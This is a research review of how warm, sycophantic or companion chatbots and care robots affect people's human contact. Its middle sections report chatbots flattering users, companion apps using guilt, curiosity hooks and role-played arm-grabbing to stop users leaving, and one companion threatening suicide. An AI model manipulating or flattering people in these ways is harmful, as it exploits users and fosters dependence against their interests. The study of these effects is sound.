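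In spring 2025, 2,028 British adults signed up for the trial and 1,996 began it. They were each randomly assigned one of five versions of a chatbot, from −1 to +1, and talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and to use a chatbot that either could or could not remember earlier conversations. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones.

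| Outcome | Warm minus cold | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging (0–100) | +7.4 | yes |
| Likeable (0–100) | +5.4 | yes |
| Helpful (0–100) | +0.2 | no |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot (0–100) | +10.3 | yes |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 | yes |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 | yes |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD | no |
| Social health | +0.04 SD | no |

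Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 was already close to that peak, about as warm as their own model at λ = 0.28.

Memory made little difference to most outcomes. Even among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version rated how well it remembered them 13 points higher, out of 100, than the others did.

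### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually occur together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes she no longer enjoys much.

After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth the lead was 4 points. The warm versions lost 0.17 points per session while the cold ones gained 0.19, so nineteen further sessions closed most of the gap:

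11 − 19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 4

Participants' desire for the conversations did not fade in the same way. Over the month, they felt increasingly sad at the end of each week's conversations, even though they felt less and less understood. Their sadness grew faster with the warm versions.

The evidence on wanting is weaker than that on liking. The trial measured sadness with a single question, and most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. In the trial's one test of behaviour, participants could either finish at once or spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Overall, 44% said goodbye, but on average those with warm versions were not reliably more likely to do so than those with cold ones. Since everyone was paid for a fixed schedule of conversations, the trial can't show how much people would have used each version by choice.

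Kirk and colleagues also looked for individuals in whom liking fell while wanting rose, a pattern they treat as a signal of dependence. It appeared in 23% of participants. To express the effect of warmth, they used a measure from epidemiology, the number needed to harm:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share with the pattern in the warm group − share in the cold group)

About six of every 23 people given a warm chatbot would show the pattern, compared with about five of every 23 given a cold one. This is a difference of about 4.3 percentage points, and the published odds ratio of 1.28 implies shares of roughly 25% and 21%. The difference was larger between people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot and those who discussed politics with a cold one, at one extra case for every 11 people.

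"Harm" is a strong word for this, because the method uses only the direction of each trend. Someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly counts the same as someone in real distress. The statistical test was also one-sided, checking only for an increase (p = 0.025). A two-sided test would have put the result at the usual threshold of 0.05.

The finding on social health is more reassuring. This score combines loneliness with answers to the Lubben questions about friends and relatives. The margin of error for the effect of warmth ran from −0.02 to +0.10 SD, so any loss over a month was probably tiny. But the study compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so this result doesn't show how using either compares with using no chatbot. Kirk and colleagues also didn't ask whether participants wanted human company less, and becoming fonder of a chatbot doesn't imply that they did.

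The topic also had a small effect. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than that of people who discussed politics. This fits the suspicion that dwelling on personal problems every day explains some of the decline in the French trial by Fréget and colleagues.

### When a chatbot always agrees

Warmer versions of the model were also more sycophantic. On standard tests, sycophancy rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5, though these settings are slightly more extreme than those used in the trial. Some of the effects attributed to warmth may therefore have come from the model's agreeing with users.

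Commercial AI products commonly agree with their users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 50% more often, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 Americans. To isolate the effects of sycophancy, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o different instructions to create a sycophantic version, which supported whatever the user thought, and a neutral version, which set out several perspectives. Both versions had the same instructions on tone, and a second pass removed any remaining validation from the neutral version's replies.

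In the first study, 228 people described a problem and were asked what help they wanted from either a friend or relative or an AI. Those asked about a friend or relative valued emotional support (0.77 SD) and reassurance about their own worth (0.64 SD) much more than those asked about an AI, but both groups wanted practical information equally. In the second study, another 391 people talked to one of the two versions of the chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated it higher on emotional support and reassurance but no higher on information. Its advantage was therefore in the kinds of help that people mainly seek from each other.

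In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, discussed their problem with a chatbot, and then imagined raising it with that person. After using the sycophantic version, they expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (0.18 SD) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD). Someone who feels that way has less reason to ring a friend, but the study did not track whether participants rang anyone.

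The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to the sycophantic version, the neutral one, a version that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal matters. The researchers deliberately chose many topics that involved doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where agreement could do harm, so the effects may be smaller in everyday use.

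Participants who used the sycophantic version of the chatbot were less satisfied with their social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, or 0.20 SD). That difference is equivalent to about one person in five answering one point lower. Participants with the sycophantic version did not spend reliably less time with other people. They were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family.

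If friends behaved as before and people saw them as often, satisfaction may have fallen because people were comparing their friends with the chatbot. Participants felt better understood by people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points with the neutral version but only 0.13 with the sycophantic one. They felt about as well understood by other people with either version. The narrower gap accounted statistically for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. An ordinary conversation may seem worse to someone who has got used to instant agreement. This explanation is less secure than the drop itself, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot but not the feeling of being understood.

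Ibrahim and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that a flattering chatbot turns people against those they have quarrelled with. In a study of another 1,099 people, they found that one sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more, though twelve conversations might.

The drop in social satisfaction is closer to loneliness than to isolation, because participants' time with others held steady. It is unknown whether dissatisfied people start to see less of their friends after a year or two. Social satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, though preregistered, so the result needs repeating. On the main outcomes, people with weaker social ties were no more affected than others, which is further evidence against the idea that isolated users are always hit hardest.

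In the last study, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Participants had exchanged only a few messages with each version, however, and the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that early appeal can wear off.

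### Making it harder to leave

Users of companion apps often say goodbye before they log off, as they would to a person. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 11% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat records. Because a goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, the software can respond to it.

The researchers tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. They repeated this 200 times per app. They judged a reply manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something worth staying for or ignored the goodbye. Flourish, a wellbeing app, produced no such replies. The other five produced 374 in 1,000 farewells, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Each conversation was new, so the manipulative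 replies were not a response to a long relationship.

To see whether the tactics work, they had 1,161 Americans chat for fifteen minutes with a companion that they had built themselves. The software then told participants to send a goodbye, after which they could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. Chance decided which reply they received:

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Further messages |
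|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 | 0.9 |
| A complaint at not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Role-play of grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| A hint that there is "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.6 |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer, and the hint that aroused curiosity worked best. Feelings of guilt did not explain why the guilt-inducing reply worked. In the mediation analysis, curiosity accounted for part of the extra time after the hint, and anger for some of the extra messages after all the tactics. Expected enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Among those who wrote back, about three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and over 40% were polite about it. Guilt may matter more to people who have used a chatbot for months. In a follow-up with 1,160 people,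 the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

None of this measured contact with people. The hint added 82 seconds, or about eight hours a year if it worked every day, which matters little unless the user was leaving to meet somebody. The participants had also set aside time for a paid study, so they may have been in less of a hurry than someone whose dinner was ready.

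Long relationships can produce more extreme behaviour from AI companions. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Most also shared parts of their chat history. The companions coaxed them into further conversation, claimed to need their care and begged for love. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. These accounts give some support to De Freitas's suggestion that needy apps exploit people's urge to look after others. But Chen and Hiniker recruited participants through online forums and by contacting people who had posted about their experiences, so the interviews can't show how common such behaviour is.

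General assistants have milder ways of prolonging a conversation. An interviewee in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of chatbots as mental health support, complained that "every chat ends with a series of questions". Such questions may be useful, for example when the chatbot needs to know more. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable chatbot behaviour, therefore counts a tactic as a hook only if it goes beyond what the user asked for, as when a chatbot withholds information to create a cliffhanger.

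### Why companies might end up with these features

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, all of which tend to increase with use. If a company tested two replies to a user's goodbye and kept the one that led to longer sessions, it would choose the hint of "one more thing" because sessions would last 82 seconds longer. This could happen even if nobody at the company meant to manipulate anyone.

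Relationship-seeking could spread in the same way. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that a message expressing romantic interest predicted that the conversation would continue for more than twice as long. The message may not be the cause, since people who flirt with a chatbot may already have planned to talk for longer, but a company that selects for long conversations would favour romance either way.

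The results from the six apps fit this account only loosely. Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, which may be why it did not try to keep users from leaving. But PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising, and they had the highest, second-highest and lowest rates among the other five. De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the replies came from training, the companies' instructions or a side effect of the two. On some of the apps, users write many of the characters, which may be part of the reason.

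Customers can punish manipulation by leaving, but mainly when they notice it. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the guilt-inducing reply and 74 after the grabbed arm, but only 43 after the hint. A company worried about its reputation would therefore stop using guilt but keep using curiosity, the more effective tactic. In a talk also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) added that curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they perceive an intent to manipulate. Knowing about the tactic may therefore offer some protection.

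Training can also favour warm chatbots. Developers often show people two replies to the same message, ask which is better, and train the model to produce more replies like the preferred one. People usually make these judgements after a single conversation, when warmth is most appealing. Suppose a cold version is five points better in some other respect, and raters add this to how engaging they find each version. In the figures from Kirk and colleagues, the warm version's lead in engagement falls from 11 points after one conversation to 4 after twenty. Raters would therefore prefer the warm version by six points after one conversation, but the cold version by one point after twenty. Training on the first ratings would then select a chatbot that people would not choose after a month.

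That argument is plausible for warmth, but nobody has traced warmth through training. Researchers have done so for sycophancy, and their results complicate the usual explanation that chatbots flatter because people reward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human judgements. People chose the more agreeable of two replies more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. This preference was often strongest when the user was right and agreeing was appropriate.

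When users made moral or interpersonal claims that were wrong, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 points. Annotators recruited in five countries for Community Alignment, a dataset for studying differences in values, slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. One chatbot could therefore support someone who is unfair to a friend while another corrects them, depending partly on whose judgements the developers used.

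Sycophancy may also start before preference training, when models learn from example conversations that developers select. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each step of training. On a test of social sycophancy, such as excusing bad behaviour, one model's score rose from 41% to 77% after learning from examples, then fell to 74% after preference training. Across all three models and three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. However, these are small models, and users' tastes could still be an indirect source of the sycophancy if chatbots trained on approval wrote some of the examples.

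Other choices by developers also increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an automated grader whose criteria stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than a model trained with those values played down, although the researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven points. It is easier to argue that a different design would have avoided sycophancy if it comes from selected examples, grading criteria and profiles than if it simply reflects what people like.

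### What users would lose without them

Some users would be worse off if a company removed all of these features and sold a formal assistant that answers and stops. In the experiments with Jessie, the caring companion relieved loneliness much more than a businesslike assistant did. Kirk and colleagues found that warmth improved people's mood after a conversation, though the effect shrank over the month. Warmth also made them slightly more comfortable sharing personal thoughts, which could matter to someone who has told nobody else about a debt or an illness.

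This defence does not apply to the farewell tactics. People who received the hint stayed longer but did not find the prospect of continuing the conversation any more enjoyable, so users would probably lose little if a company removed it.

Sycophancy is harder to judge because comforting people often involves agreeing with them. A woman whose mother has just died does not need a counter-argument, and a tenant who is right about his landlord should be told so. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore count agreement as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction or doubt. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) likewise separates empathy from endorsement. A chatbot can acknowledge that someone is afraid without agreeing that his neighbours are spying on him. The paper describes frightened users whose chatbots kept affirming their delusions when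 they could have offered everyday explanations.

Keeping the empathy while removing the endorsement takes deliberate work, because making a model warmer tends to make it more sycophantic. The three-week trial suggests that this is partly possible, since participants felt increasingly understood by the neutral chatbot, although less than by the sycophantic one.

How much warmth people need probably depends on who they are. The British participants found the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones, and they grew to prefer the cold ones. Most had no particular need for company. The same trial might have different results among housebound or bereaved people.

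Replacing romance with a more practical role may not solve the problem either. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 8,207 interactions with AI companions that people described on Reddit. It inferred strong attachment in 15% of interactions with romantic partners, but linked disruption of daily life, including damage to relationships and personal goals, most often to companions in the role of a coach (25%) or guardian (19%). These figures depend on what people chose to post and how the researchers' software interpreted it, so they can't show that coaches are more dangerous than romantic partners. A company that replaced romantic companions with coaches would still have to check whether its users were seeing less of their friends.

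## Care robots and automated services: when an organisation replaces the person

When an organisation replaces a worker with a machine, a manager makes the decision, and the person who loses contact may hear of it only afterwards. A care-home resident cannot rehire the cleaner whom a robot replaced, whereas someone who finds that a companion app keeps her at home can delete it. The defence that adults may spend their evenings as they like is therefore much weaker here. People also install an app for company or help, while a care home or a bank may buy a machine mainly to save wages.

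Consent is especially weak in dementia care, where researchers have tested most companion robots. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) tested PARO, a robot seal, in Japanese group homes for people with dementia. Relatives and guardians gave written consent. Staff also asked residents aloud for their consent where they could, and left out anyone who seemed to dislike the robot. Outside a trial, residents depend on the home to take these precautions.

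### Why help from a robot could mean fewer visits

The best-known case against care robots comes from Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*. Robert Sparrow is a philosopher and Linda Sparrow an aged-care consultant. Their first argument has four steps:

1. For many frail older people, the only regular company is the staff who wash, dress and feed them or clean their rooms.
2. When a robot saves labour, a home can either give the same residents more attention or employ fewer staff.
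3. Homes are under strong pressure to employ fewer. Staff accounted for 75–80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes, which had little scope to raise their income.
4. Homes will therefore cut staff, and residents will see fewer people.

Sparrow and Sparrow call any reduction in care home residents' human contact indefensible, because they have so little already. They object even to a robot that only cleans floors if it reduces this contact, since residents chat with a human cleaner and can tell her where the armchair should go. Having another person take their wishes seriously gives residents a little control over their lives, which they would not get from a machine that moved the chair equally well. Sparrow and Sparrow accept robots that lift residents or carry trays if staff hours stay the same, but they doubt that this will happen.

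The third step is hard to reconcile with another of their claims, that it will be hard for robots to compete on price with badly paid care workers. If robots save no money, managers have no financial reason to replace anyone. The argument is best read as a claim about what will happen if robots become cheap and capable enough for wide use.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *Granny and the robots*, list six concerns:

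- older people could have less human contact;
- they could feel like objects if robots lift or move them without asking;
- monitoring robots could invade their privacy;
- robots that stop them from doing risky things could restrict their freedom;
- robot companions could deceive them or treat them like children;
- if a confused person controls a robot, it is unclear which orders it should follow and who answers for an accident.

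Sparrow and Sparrow worried that robots would reduce older people's contact with care staff. "Granny and the Robots" adds that relatives may visit less too. A daughter who can check on her mother through a robot's camera may drive over less often, and a robot that talks could ease the family's guilt about staying away: "Don't worry about Granny, she's got the robot to talk to".

But Sharkey and Sharkey also think that robots could increase contact if used well. A robotic wheelchair could get someone to a social club. A robot pet gives visitors something to talk about, and one 84-year-old man talked much more to his children after he was introduced to AIBO, Sony's robot dog. They also point out that dependence on staff can be humiliating, and quote a woman whose husband had spent an hour and a half asking hospital nurses for a urine bottle. When she complained, a nurse told her they would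 have changed the sheets. If a machine had helped him instead, he would not have lost any worthwhile company.

### Is the argument a slippery slope?

In a slippery-slope argument, a harmless first step leads through a series of others to a bad end. Prescott (2013), in *Sunny uplands or slippery slopes?*, objects that such arguments often overrate the chance of reaching the end. Suppose that each falling tree in a forest has a 90% chance of knocking down one neighbour. The expected number of fallen trees is only ten:

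1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10

Prescott, a robotics researcher, argues that robots will leave older people isolated only if four conditions hold, and he doubts each of them:

- Robots can work without supervision. He expects people and robots to work in teams for a long time.
- Homes do not use the time saved for more human care. He thinks carers freed from cleaning may spend more time talking to residents.
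- Older people do nothing to make up for the loss. He expects a generation used to the internet to find company there.
- Governments and care providers consider human contact unimportant. He points out that older voters are numerous and can remove a government that neglects them.

If each condition had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all four would be about 24%.

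This is a good reply to the worst case, a home in which residents deal only with machines, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that contact will fall. A resident loses her chat with the cleaner as soon as the cleaner stops coming. This can happen even if the manager thinks the chat is important, because the cleaning budget does not record it. The conditions are also linked, because a shortage of money makes a home more likely both to choose robots that need little supervision and to keep the savings. A person with advanced dementia is also unlikely to arrange company for herself online. The main factual dispute is over the second condition, what homes do with the time they save.

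Another reply is that many older people who live alone have no visitors for a robot to replace. But in a care home, residents without family or friends have the most to lose when staff come less often. Sparrow and Sparrow also reject the question of whether older people would prefer a robot to no carer at all, because a society could pay for more human care instead. They propose that a representative group of older people consider the real alternatives, question experts and then vote.

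Low pay for exhausting work may be part of the reason Japan is short of care workers. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) cites official estimates that the country will be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040, which may make human care look like an unrealistic alternative to automation. It also reports that care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, only 7% above the average minimum wage.

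### What care homes did with the time

How much company a resident gets from staff depends on three things:

contact per resident = staff hours × share of those hours spent with residents ÷ number of residents

Eggleston and colleagues studied staffing in about 860 Japanese nursing homes in 2017. They used regional differences in subsidies to estimate the effect of robots, because directly comparing homes with and without robots could mislead. A well-run home may be better at both buying equipment and keeping staff. Some regional governments typically paid half the price of a robot, up to about $1,000, while others paid nothing. If the regions were otherwise alike, staffing differences that correspond to the differences in subsidies should come from the robots.

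*Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, from Shorenstein APARC, the Stanford centre where Eggleston works, reports that homes with robots had about 26% more staff and less trouble keeping them. These results contradict the prediction that robots will drive out staff. All the extra staff were on flexible contracts, often part-time, so total hours worked probably rose by less than 26%.

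The Japanese study is also a weak test of the argument about costs, because the homes in it are non-profit by law and have to meet government staffing ratios. A profit-making company in a country without such ratios would be freer to cut staff.

The same research group surveyed nursing homes again in 2020 and 2022. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) found that care workers' effort shifted towards "human touch" tasks as robots took over others. This is the most direct support for Prescott's second point. According to a Cato Institute summary of the research, doubling the number of monitoring robots was associated with about 3% more care staff. Homes with more robots also used restraints less and had fewer cases of bed sores, but robots that help residents move around were associated with more falls.

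However, homes with more monitoring and lifting robots also had more residents. In the formula, staff numbers and the share of time spent with residents rose, but so did the number of people sharing that time. Any one resident could have had more company or less. These findings are also associations, so growing homes may have hired staff, admitted residents and bought robots at the same time.

In an earlier review, *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, Haltaufderheide, Lucht and colleagues (2023) examined 39 reports, published up to 2021, on robots and similar devices in care. They found no evidence that the devices relieved staff of tasks or that staff used any time saved for other care. They suspect that staff instead become supervisors of the machines. Social Europe's *Robots in social care* claims that this has happened in Japan, but it draws on a report commissioned by a federation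 of public service unions, which has an interest in protecting jobs.

The effect on human contact also depends on which tasks a home automates. Social Europe describes a survey of 3,800 Finnish care workers, who accepted robots most readily for tasks that involved no direct care. That would include cleaning, which Sparrow and Sparrow wanted to keep for people. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), participants said that checking a patient's vital signs is also a chance to connect and offer emotional support. A patient could lose that contact if a sensor took the readings instead.

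### PARO, ElliQ and talking to people

PARO is a robot that looks like a baby seal, responds to touch and sound, and moves its head and flippers. In the largest trial, 415 Australian care-home residents with dementia received PARO, a plush toy or their usual care. Those with PARO or the toy had three fifteen-minute sessions a week for ten weeks. *Artificial intelligence-enabled social robots for facilitating social interactions in patients with dementia* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that residents looked at and talked to PARO more than the toy. PARO also improved mood more than usual care did, according to Haltaufderheide and colleagues, but there were few other differences between the robot and the toy, and the toy was far better value for money.

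Wang and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of robots in dementia care, and 15 reported more social interaction. Many of these studies counted talking to the robot as social interaction, which cannot show whether people had more contact with each other. Four of them measured something closer to that:

| Robot and country | People | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sota, Japan | 2 | Before and after | Conversations with care workers rose from 11.3 to 14.5, and with residents from 1.5 to 10.3 |
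| PARO, New Zealand | 24 | Quizzes, bingo and other usual activities | More communication with staff (a score of 46.9 against 25.5) |
| PARO, Norway | 23 | Week 2 against week 10 | Smiling and laughing at other participants rose from 0.8% to 1.5% |
| Robot cats and dogs, UK | 63 | Homes without the robots | No reliable difference in communication |

None of these results suggests that a robot reduced conversation, and three suggest that it gave people something to talk about. But the Sota study, the only one here to count conversations with staff before and after a robot arrived, followed two women for four days, which is probably too short for the novelty to wear off. The British trial was closer to ordinary life because it lasted sixteen weeks and let homes use the robots as they saw fit. It found no benefit.

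These studies also did not change staffing, so they tested a robot added to human care. Haltaufderheide and colleagues note that PARO's social benefits appeared in group sessions and not when residents used it individually. If a member of staff has to run the group, the extra conversation depends on staff time, and a home that used the robot to save that time would lose that conversation.

Inoue and colleagues tested the cheaper arrangement in six group homes. Staff put PARO on a table for an hour, invited residents to play with it and then kept out of the way. Some homes did this once a week and others three times. After a month, the change in staff burden, measured on a scale from 0 to 60, was 3.3 points better in the homes with three sessions. Residents' symptoms did not reliably differ between the two groups of homes.

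The burden result is uncertain, because the pandemic ended the trial early with 85 residents instead of the planned 147, and the two groups differed at the start. The senior care workers who gave the scores also knew how often the robot came. PARO's developer was a co-author, though he took no part in collecting or analysing the data. Even if the result is right, its effect on human contact is unclear. Less tired staff may be kinder and more patient, as Inoue and colleagues hope, but a robot that occupies residents without staff present could also let a manager employ fewer staff.

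ElliQ is a talking tabletop robot for older people that makes conversation, gives reminders and encourages them to contact family and friends. Healthcare organisations in the United States and Canada have supplied it through 15 programmes. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites a study in which 80% of 173 people who used it for 30 days agreed that they felt less lonely. This is weak evidence because the study had no comparison group and people may want to be polite about a robot they have been given. ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, also has a stake in the findings and, according to *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, raised venture funding partly for "evidence generation".

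Studies with comparison groups are more informative. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) describes one in which 30 older people living alone had a care robot for two months and 30 did not. Those with the robot improved more on measures of social isolation, loneliness and depression. A study of another robot, Hyodol, found no reliable change in loneliness. In interviews in London and Osaka, people who tried a talking robot liked the idea of company but worried that it would replace human contact.

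### Do relatives visit less?

Hung, Wong and colleagues (2025) put video-call robots in Canadian care homes (*The Impact of Telepresence Robots on Family Caregivers and Residents*). Each was a tablet on a wheeled stand that relatives could steer from home, so residents did not have to find a phone or press a button. Over two months, the 18 residents became less lonely. The 17 relatives, most of them daughters, reported less strain, with their average score falling from 21.5 to 15.8 on a scale from 0 to 48.

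Families said that the calls complemented their visits and made them feel less guilty. Feeling less guilty is good for a daughter who lives far away and visits when she can, but Sharkey and Sharkey expected robots to reduce visits by easing guilt, which is one reason people visit. The trial had no comparison group, and its questionnaires did not count visits. *Using a Robot to Address the Well-Being, Social Isolation, and Loneliness* (2025) reports that another video-call robot "did not replace actual visits", but that trial lasted only six weeks, and a family's habit of visiting every Sunday could take much longer to weaken.

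### Does the comfort depend on deception?

The second argument from Sparrow and Sparrow would apply even if a home kept all its staff:

1. A robot cannot care about anyone.
2. People who feel that a robot cares about them are therefore mistaken, whether or not they are aware of holding the belief.
3. People want to be loved, and falsely believing that they are loved does not give them this.
4. The robot therefore does not improve their lives, and giving it to them as a companion is a disrespectful deception.

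The third step relies on Nozick's experience machine and has the same difficulties. Sharkey and Sharkey dispute the second step. An older woman may enjoy treating a robot as if it understood her while knowing that it does not, much as people cry at a play. Some benefits also come from conversations with other people that a robot prompts, and these involve no false belief. Sparrow and Sparrow accept that a robot can amuse someone who is not deceived, but compare this to an interesting view from the window, which is pleasant but a poor substitute for company.

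The trials with plush toys give some support to Sharkey and Sharkey. If PARO comforted people because they believed it was fond of them, a toy that never responds should have comforted them much less. Holding something soft may be enough to comfort them. Sharkey and Sharkey also cite the director of a Japanese care home where residents tired of a talking robot after about a month. The director remarked that "stuffed animals are more popular".

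But someone with severe dementia may mistake even a toy for a live animal, and may be unable to remember that she is pretending. The defence is therefore weakest for many of the people to whom homes offer these robots. Even so, a false belief about a pet seems less serious than a false belief about a friend. Someone who thinks PARO is a seal will not count on it to notice that she is ill, but she might count on a talking robot if she thinks it cares about her.

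### Tills, bank branches and telephone lines

Automation in shops and banks mostly removes brief contact with weak ties. The musician David Byrne suspects this is often intended. In Rotary's *Where's the human touch?* (2023), he discusses online shopping, ride-hailing apps and automated shops, and calls the loss of human interaction "a desired feature". He suggests that engineers tend to see dealing with people as slow and complicated, and may design it out of their products without realising it.

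Byrne infers the aim from how many products have the same result. This is weak evidence, because companies trying to save on wages would produce that result too, and he himself mentions retailers' narrow profit margins. The two explanations can be told apart, since a bank that cared only about costs would keep staff wherever they brought in more than their wages, perhaps by selling mortgages, whereas a bank that wanted to avoid human interaction would replace them even there. Either way, the loss is the same for a customer who misses talking to the cashier.

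Byrne's shopping trip shows how an organisation can shape a choice that looks free. His local Whole Foods used to have perhaps a dozen cashiers. Around the day before Thanksgiving it had about three, each with a queue, so he used a self-service till. The shop could count him as preferring the machine, although its own staffing determined how long he would have to wait for a cashier. When he had trouble scanning his Brussels sprouts, a man came over to help, so Byrne still spoke to somebody. People and machines were working as a team, as Prescott predicted they would in care.

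Some customers lose much more than others from the same change. Suppose a new till and a banking app remove two conversations a week. An office worker who talks to thirty people a week loses about 7% of her conversations, while a retired man who talks to four people loses half of his. The coffee-shop experiment suggests these chats cheer people up, at least briefly, but some people are glad to lose them. Byrne recalls finding many social interactions extremely uncomfortable when he was growing up.

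The harm also depends on the kind of service. A man who goes to the same bank branch every Friday may come to know the clerk, and closing the branch ends that tie. Someone who rings a call centre usually reaches a stranger he won't speak to again, so he loses little company when the line is automated. He may still lose the only person who could make an exception for him, which is one reason for a right to a human alternative. A shopper who misses the cashiers may be able to go to another shop, but the man at the bank has no such choice if his was the last branch in town.

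## How to assess a product for isolating effects

Before closing a branch, a bank could find out which customers come in every week and whom else they talk to. A company could make a similar check before releasing an app, but there is little sign that many do. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) describes a lack of independent safety testing, risk assessment and incident reporting for commercial chatbots.

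An assessment of isolating effects would take seven steps:

1. List the contacts between people that the product touches.
2. Work out who would lose each contact, including people who never use the product.
3. Choose what to compare the product with.
4. Choose measures of contact as well as of feelings.
5. Set the result that would force a change.
6. Test the product before release.
7. Keep measuring after release.

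Before it sees any data, the company should decide what results would force a change, because afterwards it can usually find a reason to accept a loss.

### Who would lose what

Suppose a university plans to give its 20,000 students an AI study assistant. At present, a student stuck on an exercise might message a classmate, stay behind after a seminar, ask a librarian or ring an older sister. To list the human contacts the assistant might replace, the university could ask fifty students to note for a week whom they turned to for help and what else they talked about.

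If a student asks the assistant instead of a classmate, the classmate loses a conversation too, even if she never uses the assistant. A lecturer with 200 students may be glad of fewer emails. First-year students probably have the most to lose, since asking for help is one way to meet people. A part-time student who goes straight home to her children may rarely talk to classmates anyway.

The university could compare students who have the assistant with students who don't, many of whom would keep using ChatGPT as they already do. That comparison would measure the effect of the university's decision to provide the assistant. To learn whether a better design exists, the university would also need to compare the assistant with a different version, such as one that lets classmates see and answer each other's questions.

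### What existing checklists ask

Published checklists can help with these early steps. The *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission set up, is a set of questions organisations can use to evaluate their own systems. More than 350 stakeholders took part in a 2019 pilot of the first version, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). Rossberg and Visentin's *Emotional Impact* quotes two questions from that first version. The final list, from July 2020, is shorter.

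BS 8611 is British guidance on the ethics of robots, published in 2016 and revised in 2023. *RoboTed* (2020), a case study in assessing ethical risk, gives examples of the social hazards that BS 8611 covers. Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm* offers questions for anyone who builds technology.

| Checklist | Wording | Applied to the study assistant |
|---|---|---|
| EU list, 2019 pilot | Whether the system "encourages humans to develop attachment and empathy towards the system" | Misses a student who feels nothing for the assistant but stops asking classmates |
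| EU list, 2019 pilot | Whether it "clearly signals that its social interaction is simulated" | Students know this already |
| BS 8611, 2016 edition | Hazards such as deception, addiction and loss of employment | Could reveal heavy use, but not a classmate's lost conversations |
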